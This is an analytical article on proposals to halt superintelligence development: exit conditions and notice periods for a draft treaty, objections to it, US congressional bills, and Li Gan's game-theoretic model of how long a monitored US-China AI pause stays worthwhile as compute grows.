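### How the treaty would end

A ban meant to last only until superintelligence became safe would need a way to end. Finke reviewed the exit clauses of earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found that none set specific conditions for ending a treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The clauses mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave early.

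Finke assumes a limit on training compute that governments would raise in steps, and calls whatever triggers an increase a relaxation condition. He judges each condition by four criteria, given here from most to least important. It should be accurate, meaning it tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try hard to satisfy it on paper. It should leave states enough sovereignty that they don't feel trapped. The parties should be able to verify that someone has met it. Preferably, it should also have worked in earlier treaties.

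| Candidate condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limit is permanent | Medium | High | Low | It may continue after the danger has passed |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | Companies can prepare to race on the day it ends |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Other members may dispute the reason |
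| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Safety under the limit doesn't prove safety without it |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | It needs unprecedented cooperation and could become very powerful |
| Progress in safety research and preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Experts disagree about what counts as enough |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | The parties may never agree on them |

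Progress in preparation comes closest to what the Statement's signatories want, but it is hard to turn into a test. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe, though they might not accept the answer. They could require proof that a system can't produce harmful output, but many developers consider such proof impossible. Or they could pay people to attack a model, though relying on the results could mean the condition is met too early. In one trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding an input that made a system misbehave in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people succeeded within five days.

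Finke therefore recommends an agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions. If the parties can't agree on them by then, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This makes it easier to sign, but it favours whichever country wants to race, because that country only has to refuse both the conditions and the extension. Under the Statement, disagreement would keep the ban in place. (How long a pause could hold in practice is a separate question.)

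Members could also leave earlier by giving notice. Finke thinks they should be free to resume work before a country outside the treaty overtakes them. He imagines a country that was once far behind, has just acquired enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest plan for a frontier data centre that uses a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, takes 12 months, but the fastest construction of any frontier data centre so far took about four. He therefore recommends four months' notice. About 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites had notice periods of four months or less.

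The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice because they worry more about the country that leaves. During that year, the departing country would have to disable its large AI clusters and chip-making machines or hand them over, and it would still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. Finke's argument fits a threat from outside the treaty better than one from a member. The United States and China already have large data centres, so either could prepare a training run during the four months' notice and start it as soon as that period ended. If the locks described above existed, the notice period would matter less.

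### Objections to the treaty

Scher and colleagues admit that a long halt would forgo benefits. They would let today's models keep running, and the technical body could exempt larger systems for medicine or self-driving cars. This reduces the loss, but how much depends on whether specialised systems can replace better general ones. If a stronger general model would have found treatments that no specialised system could find, some people will die whom those treatments would have saved. A supporter of the treaty has to accept that loss and argue that the danger from superintelligence is greater.

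The treatment of researchers is more troubling. Officials might interview them, track their employment and install monitoring software on their computers, and a scientist could go to prison for developing an idea. Mass screening would also flag many innocent people. If 50,000 researchers, ten of them cheating, took a lie-detector test that is right 90 percent of the time, it would flag nine cheats and about 5,000 innocent researchers. In the United States, a ban on publishing might violate the First Amendment. In 1979 the government dropped a case that could have tested its power to keep privately developed ideas about the hydrogen bomb secret.

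Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. They also argue that the present course is worse for freedom, because a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. That comparison will persuade only those who think such a system is likely to arrive soon, because everyone else would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a speculative dictatorship. Scher warns that governments could misuse the checks for political repression, and prefers automated reviews that show a human only suspected violations. Starting with whistleblowers and company audits would also be less intrusive than starting with individual scientists' home computers.

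A country that stays out could undo the whole arrangement with one release. The draft estimates that an American halt alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. It proposes denying outsiders chips and pressing them to join. That could work against a country that has to import its chips, but it would work less well if China left after building up its own chip industry, or if algorithms improved enough that old chips would do.

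The treaty would also give lasting authority to very few governments. The two founding governments could amend it by agreement between themselves, and the changes would bind every other member. A country such as Brazil or India could make suggestions and attend a conference every three years. The draft defends the small council as quicker to respond, and allows it to expand. But decisions about when the ban should end can take years, so the need for speed doesn't justify excluding other countries from them. Giving those countries a vote on that question would barely slow the response to an emergency and would make the treaty easier to defend as a global public good.

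Some people doubt that the danger warrants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They argue that no government would accept such odds from a nuclear plant. But most of the researchers did not put the chance that high, and the treaty would also bring risks, including war over a data centre. Suppose a treaty would cut the danger from 10 percent to 6 but add a 1 percent chance of an equally bad war. It would still be worth having. If the original danger were only 1 percent and the treaty cut it by the same proportion, the added risk of war would outweigh the benefit.

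A person could reasonably accept those figures and still not want to sign now. For such people, the draft proposes proceeding in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building steps, because chips keep spreading and algorithms keep improving. The early measures, such as locating the chips, would be useful even if governments never agreed to the ban.

### Support in Congress

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. Sanders wanted it to be an election issue and said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

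The House bill described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft treaty's limit, until the department had its staff and safety rules in place. It would also ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

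In early November Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, said that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democrats' agenda "on day 1". By then neither bill had left committee. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, and Sanders intends to reintroduce his in January.

The new Congress will be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, though many may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills rather than a ban on superintelligence. Democratic leaders haven't settled on a plan. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI. But some incoming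 committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own powers.

The Trump administration opposes mandatory licensing of new models, and Trump could veto a ban. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. For a treaty, a president would have to negotiate it and two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. Without a treaty, an American ban would be a halt by one country, which Scher and colleagues expect to gain about six months.

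## How long a US-China pause could last

A pause in AI development can become easier to break the longer it lasts, even if everyone complies. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a plan in which the United States and China stop advancing their most capable AI for five years. In November Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model of how long two rivals would have reason to keep such an agreement. In his main example, the answer is about a year and seven months.

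### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls its Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and that Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, summarises a timetable in which the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and both sides open their research to view. The agreement therefore has to last eleven years, including five in which frontier AI does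 not advance.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, calls a joint regulatory regime for AI the plan's linchpin. In July, Kokotajlo discussed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast how the two countries could reach such an agreement and what might happen if they didn't (summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Another summary of the interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, explains that each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check, with no single global regulator. It estimates that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in data centres large enough to declare, and expects the checking equipment to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

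The remaining 1 percent could still be a lot of chips. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate equals about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before allowing for the chance of detection. The AI Futures Project still gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of winning, because it would have to both stay hidden and progress fast enough.

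*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan makes compute visible to both governments but has no procedure for reaching decisions. That gap would cause the most trouble in 2040, when American experts might think it safe to restart and Chinese experts might disagree, because the inspectors' chip counts would not resolve that disagreement.

### How a follower catches up

Gan's model has a leader and a follower six months behind it. It measures capability on a scale that starts at 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, and reaches 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1. If *L* is the leader's capability and *B* the follower's, the follower's progress per month is

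*a* × exp(γ*t*) × φ(*B*) + δ × (*L* − *B*).

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research. Its speed at the start is *a*, and exp(γ*t*) is the growth in its research capacity after *t* months. Compute doubles every six months in the model, but quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles once a year. φ(*B*) is the help AI gives to AI research, which rises tenfold between the two ends of the scale.

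The term after the plus sign is diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader to the follower. Each month, diffusion closes a share δ, about 10.6 percent, of the gap. It stops when the follower catches up, because there is nothing left to copy.

A follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start and weakens as the gap narrows. In a simplified example, the follower's own research advances at a constant rate and the gap is 100 units. The follower initially closes about 16.6 units a month, four fifths of that through diffusion. At that pace it would catch up in six months. But because diffusion weakens, it closes only 69 units in that time and needs another six months for the remaining 31.

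Gan chose values for *a* and δ that reproduce the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time. The 81 percent share of diffusion follows from those values and has not been measured.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

With these numbers, a leader can pause alone for twelve months before the follower overtakes it. Two countries can pause for longer if they do it together, because neither gains on the other. The table gives Gan's simulated chance of a global catastrophe when safety research continues throughout.

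| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |
| Both pause for 48 months | 1.5% |

In the first year of the pause, the follower's cooperation lowers the danger by only two percentage points. It matters mainly because it allows a second and third year, which remove most of the remaining risk.

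All these figures assume that the first country to reach the top of the scale ends the danger from both countries, for instance by using its AI to defend against the other's. If the slower country's development stays dangerous until it also reaches the top, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 7 percent. A pause would then help much less unless the slower country's safety also improved.

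A leader could slow down instead of stopping. To stay ahead until it finishes, it has to devote about 0.85 percent of its compute to capability research. If it uses only 0.5 percent for that and a quarter for safety, the follower passes it after about 20 months.

In this model, some national safety rules make the world less safe. If the leader has no rival, a ceiling on its monthly risk cuts the danger its own AI poses from 75 to 65 percent. With a rival racing, the same ceiling raises the global danger from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when its AI is very capable, and this lets the less careful follower catch up. A rule that spreads the delay evenly does better. If the leader keeps 5 percent of its compute on capability research and 25 percent on safety from the beginning, the global danger falls to 41 percent.

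### The shrinking response window

If both countries have paused and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower overtakes it. So the time it has to discover the violation is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

At the start of the pause the catch-up time is twelve months. While both countries comply, their AI doesn't improve and the gap between their best models stays the same. But their compute keeps growing, so a follower that cheats later can do research faster from the first day. After a year of full compliance the catch-up time is 8.61 months, and after two years it is 5.74.

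An inspection system that is fast enough at the start can therefore become too slow. If inspectors find any violation within ten months, the leader can respond in time to cheating that begins on the first day. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause, the inspectors find out more than a month after it has overtaken the leader.

### When monitoring costs too much

Gan then asks when it would pay to cheat. Each government values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. It expects to have half the control unless one side breaks out successfully and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2. A joint pause is then worth

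0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

to each country. By the same method a race is worth 1.0, a successful breakout 3.2, and waiting while the other breaks out 0.6. Without inspections this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Monitoring changes the bet. Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would uncover a secret programme, in findings per month, and let *w* be the response window. The chance that a cheat escapes detection for the whole window is exp(−*mw*). If inspectors catch it, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only the 1.0 of a race. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

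exp(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, that is, as long as *mw* ≥ 0.383.

That requires only a 32 percent chance of detection, which 0.032 findings a month would provide over a twelve-month window. Halving the window doubles the required rate.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. In the example each country pays 27*m*, and a joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, inspectors can deter cheating only if the window is at least

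0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. The next table follows the example through two years, on the assumption that the leader can restart immediately.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
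| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

After month 18.9 of a pause, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make a breakout not worth trying on average, but it is a low standard for a matter of national survival, because a government that tries anyway will succeed 68 percent of the time. Even with the full twelve-month window, a leader who wanted a 90 percent chance of catching a breakout would need monitoring that cost about 5.2, more than three times the gain from the agreement.

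### Compared with sixty months

Gan varies the terms to find out how much longer the agreement could last. His examples use a planned pause of 36 months.

| Terms | Window needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
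| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at double the cost | 13.79 | Never |

With matched safety research, the follower commits to as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors check that too. This makes the pause safer and so more valuable, which means both countries will pay more for monitoring and be less tempted to cheat. Gan estimates that matching cuts the danger by about a third over a 36-month pause. The benefit disappears if the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

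If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of nearly 14 months, but they have only 12 on the first day. At half the cost, monitoring would cover the whole 36-month pause, because after month 31.8 the scheduled restart comes before a cheat could catch up.

In the main example too, if the countries planned from the outset to restart after about 25 months, a follower that began cheating after month 18.9 wouldn't have time to overtake the leader, though it could still narrow the gap. So this example supports a fixed pause of roughly two years.

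Plan A proposes a five-year pause. If the follower's equation is extended over all sixty months, halving Gan's monitoring cost keeps cooperation worthwhile until about month 37. Near the end, the window is only about five weeks, and to keep cooperation worthwhile monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth of what Gan assumes. The AI Futures Project expects checking equipment to be cheap, but Gan's figure of 27 isn't a sum of money, so it can't be compared with an extra 1 percent on the price of a data centre.

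The comparison is also loose because the two pauses happen at different levels of capability. Gan has countries pause at the bottom of his scale, when AI can first automate engineering work. Under Plan A, they pause at the top, when AI makes research ten times as fast, and a secret project would have that help too. But the countries in Plan A would have had six years of practice at inspecting each other before the pause began.

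### When the two countries are nearly equal

A follower that depends less on the leader's ideas catches up faster, because its own research doesn't slow as the gap closes. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the main example, a pause agreement with such a follower could never start, but it could if monitoring cost half as much.

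If the countries have equally capable AI, a country that secretly advances takes the lead on the first day. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring will deter cheating. If a decisive lead requires the equivalent of twelve months of full-speed progress, cooperation is worthwhile until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, cooperation is never worthwhile.

Finke estimates that the United States is now seven months ahead of China, which is close to the gap in Gan's example. China also has much less compute, partly because of American export controls. If China closed either gap before 2035, Plan A's pause would start with a window much shorter than twelve months.

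Plan A might itself help close the capability gap. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at its most basic, an arms control deal, and welcomes openness about research as a way to learn what is dangerous and stop doing it. Openness would also make new discoveries harder to hide, but the follower would learn everything the leader knows. In Gan's model, better security at the leading laboratories has the opposite effect, and halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Under Plan A, the leader would therefore give up some of its head start in exchange for a better chance of noticing a breakout.

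The length of a worthwhile pause also depends on how much control each country expects to have after a race. If the leader expects 55 percent and the follower 45, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last worthwhile month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. If the follower expects the larger share, the last worthwhile month rises to 25.7. A leader that wants a long pause therefore has a reason to offer the follower better terms than the follower could expect from racing.

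### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and no evidence supports the values it assigns to survival and control. The dates show how the parts of the model interact, but they do not forecast when a treaty would fail.

The results depend heavily on the assumed risks of catastrophe. In the game, the risk is 40 percent in a race and 10 percent in a joint pause. In the simulation, it is 80 percent in a race and 2.3 percent in a 36-month joint pause, starting from the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 percent for a leader developing at full speed. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheating follower win than restart development. The follower knows this, so inspections can't deter it from cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of a race has fallen enough to make the leader's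 threat to restart believable, and cooperation is worthwhile from then until month 10.4.

If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the leader would restart from the first day. But the pause would then prevent less harm, so the countries would pay less for monitoring. Cooperation would stop being worthwhile after 0.1 months, or after 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much. Under these payoffs, cooperation requires a government to consider AI dangerous enough to pay for inspections but not so dangerous that it would never resume.

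The model also treats being overtaken as a defeat. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, because its research is so much faster once it restarts. If all that matters is who reaches the top first, this follower gains nothing by cheating, so the risk of cheating doesn't limit how long the pause can last. Gan's result holds only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

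Some of the assumptions may make the agreement look more durable than it is. Gan fixes the leader's window for cheating at twelve months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and a twelve-month advance is decisive, the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 12.4. The cost of monitoring covers only resources and leaves out the danger, described by Coe and Vaynman, that inspectors will learn military secrets. A government might refuse inspections because of that danger even if it could easily afford them.

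A country caught cheating may also lose less than Gan assumes. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China could gain from a covert project even if it failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States in the meantime. If this raised the value of being caught from 1.0 to 1.5 and nothing else changed, inspectors would need a window of about 9.6 months, which the countries would have only until about month 9.

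It would also help if governments expected to renew the agreement many times, because they would have more to lose by cheating. In Gan's model, they make each decision as if it were the last. The speed of AI progress barely affects the date. If the leader needs 36 months instead of 18 to cross the scale, the last worthwhile month moves only from 18.9 to 19.1.

The paper is a few weeks old, and other researchers have not yet tested it. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output. The broad conclusion, that growing compute shortens the time to respond, follows from very few assumptions. The specific estimates in months need independent work before anyone relies on them.

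### Stopping the clock

A pause stays worthwhile for only a limited time because a cheat can use more compute each month, so an agreement that prevented this growth would remove the limit. With no growth in research capacity, the follower's equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months, more than twice the critical window, however long the pause lasts. Slower growth would also help. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the model, refitted to the same starting lead, puts the last worthwhile month at a little under three years.

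Plan A lets compute grow during the pause. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this makes a breakdown more dangerous, because the countries would have built huge data centres that they could switch to AI research overnight. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version of the plan could limit compute instead of algorithms, and adds that this would be easier to enforce.

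A reply beneath that post defends the original design, arguing that the plan holds back algorithms and lets monitored compute grow because ideas leak to covert projects and chips don't. This makes sense if the cheating is secret, since a hidden project would have only the chips it diverted before the deal and whatever it could smuggle afterwards, while the growth happened in data centres that inspectors watch. Gan's follower starts with its own research capacity, equal to what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. That is not far from the top of the AI Futures Project's estimate for a covert project, but Gan lets the capacity double every year. If inspectors kept the hidden stock of chips from growing, the window for a secret advance would stay long.

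A government could still break the agreement openly by taking over its declared data centres. To deter this, the AI Futures Project proposes letting each side destroy the compute that the other has built since the deal. Zvi calls this "mutually assured compute destruction" in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Each country could hold kill switches for its rival's new chips. Alternatively, each could build its new data centres abroad, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's without bombing its rival's homeland. If the switches worked, a country that broke the agreement would be left with roughly the compute it had in 2029.

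These terms would stop new chips from shortening a pause, with less sacrifice than a freeze on all new chips. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and new compute would also be useful for safety research and the rest of the economy. But the kill switches would be as unready and as open to misuse as the ones that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft treaty's main rules. Governments that refused kill switches could cap the growth of compute instead, or agree to a two-year pause and decide near its end whether they could still monitor each other well enough for another two years.
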